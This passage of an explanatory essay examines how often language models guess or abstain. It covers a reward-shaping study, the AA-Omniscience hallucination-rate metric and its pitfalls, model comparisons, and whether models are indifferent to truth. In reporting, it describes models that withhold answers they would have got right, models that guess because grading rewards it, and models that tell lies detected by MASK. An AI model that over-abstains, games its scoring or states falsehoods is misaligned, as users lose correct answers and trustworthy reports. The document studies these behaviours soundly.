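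That conclusion applies better to their questions than to forgotten birthdays. Nobody could answer most of their unanswerable questions from the material given, so the signal may show that a model recognises a defective question rather than a gap in its own memory. The features for familiar names that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to showing that a model can recognise such gaps, as does GPT-5-mini's record of withholding answers that would mostly have been wrong.

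Training can make models abstain more, but they lose correct answers too. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an amount that they varied. With 0.3 for abstaining, the results for Qwen-3-4B were:

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
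|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Original, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Compared with the original that had to answer, wrong answers fell by 22 points and right answers by nearly 20. Almost half of the withheld answers would apparently have been right. This sounds like a poor bargain, but it is what the reward asked for. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining for 0.3 is better whenever p is below 65%. The average reward per question rose from 0.35 to 0.50, while plain accuracy fell by 20 points. (The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by up to ten points.)

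The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question at the same reward. It originally got fewer than half of them right, so answering everything earned a negative reward on average, and always abstaining was an easy way to improve. But on open-ended mathematics problems it almost never answered "I don't know", so training had no such answers to reward. Jha and colleagues first had to train it on examples that gave "I don't know" as the answer. Wrong answers then fell from 50% to 26%, and right ones from 50% to 35%.

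### How often current models guess

Since late 2025, one widely followed test has penalised wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, introduced it on the grounds that scoring without a penalty gives models and their developers a reason to attempt every question. The test, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes, reports accuracy separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines that rate as

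wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It can mislead anyone who reads it as the share of all answers that are false. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 12 incorrectly and declines 8 has a rate of 60%. A model that answers 20 correctly, answers 32 incorrectly and declines 48 has a rate of 40%, although it gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

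In autumn 2026 the rates for strong models differed enormously:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |

The two Gemini figures come from the test's page. The firm gave the figure for Claude in an October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the one for Astra in a November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

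Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and Opus about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus would rank higher on accuracy alone, but Carbon ranks higher when each wrong answer loses a point. Kalai and colleagues describe this reversal, and it occurs here in two of the strongest models available.

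Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 59%, so some of that improvement seems to have been lost. The firm revised the test in October by removing questions that had become too easy, but this should have little effect on the rate, since its calculation excludes correct answers.

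All these models sometimes lack the fact a question asks for. The prior-filling account predicts what they would say if they guessed, but it doesn't predict how often they guess, which is 4% of such cases for one model and 59% for another. That difference more likely comes from training and from developers' choices about when a model should decline to answer. A low rate doesn't prove good judgment, because a model could also achieve it by withholding many answers it would have got right.

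### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers think that "error", "guess" and "lie" all credit language models with too much. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. Since a language model produces text that sounds right, they argue, its output is bullshit even when it is true. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker is trying to mislead people about what they are doing, and "soft" if not. They hold that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

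The charge of indifference to truth fits pretraining fairly well, because predicting the next word rewards a true statement only if people tend to write it. It fits later training less well, because right-or-wrong grading gives a point for a true answer and none for a false one. An admission of ignorance also gets no points, so this grading encourages guessing, just as an exam does when a student wants to be right and has no reason to leave a blank.

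The experiments also show that some outputs depend on something like an estimate of the truth. GPT-5-mini mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong, and models abstained more as Kalai and colleagues raised the stated threshold for answering. To tell the lies that MASK found, a model must represent the truth it departs from, which makes those lies closer to the work of Frankfurt's liar than of his bullshitter. A defender of the charge of bullshit can reply that caring about truth takes more than this dependence, and no benchmark can settle that. The charge is most convincing about tone, because a model can state a made-up birthday as flatly as one it has learned from hundreds of pages, and the reader can't tell from the wording which is which.
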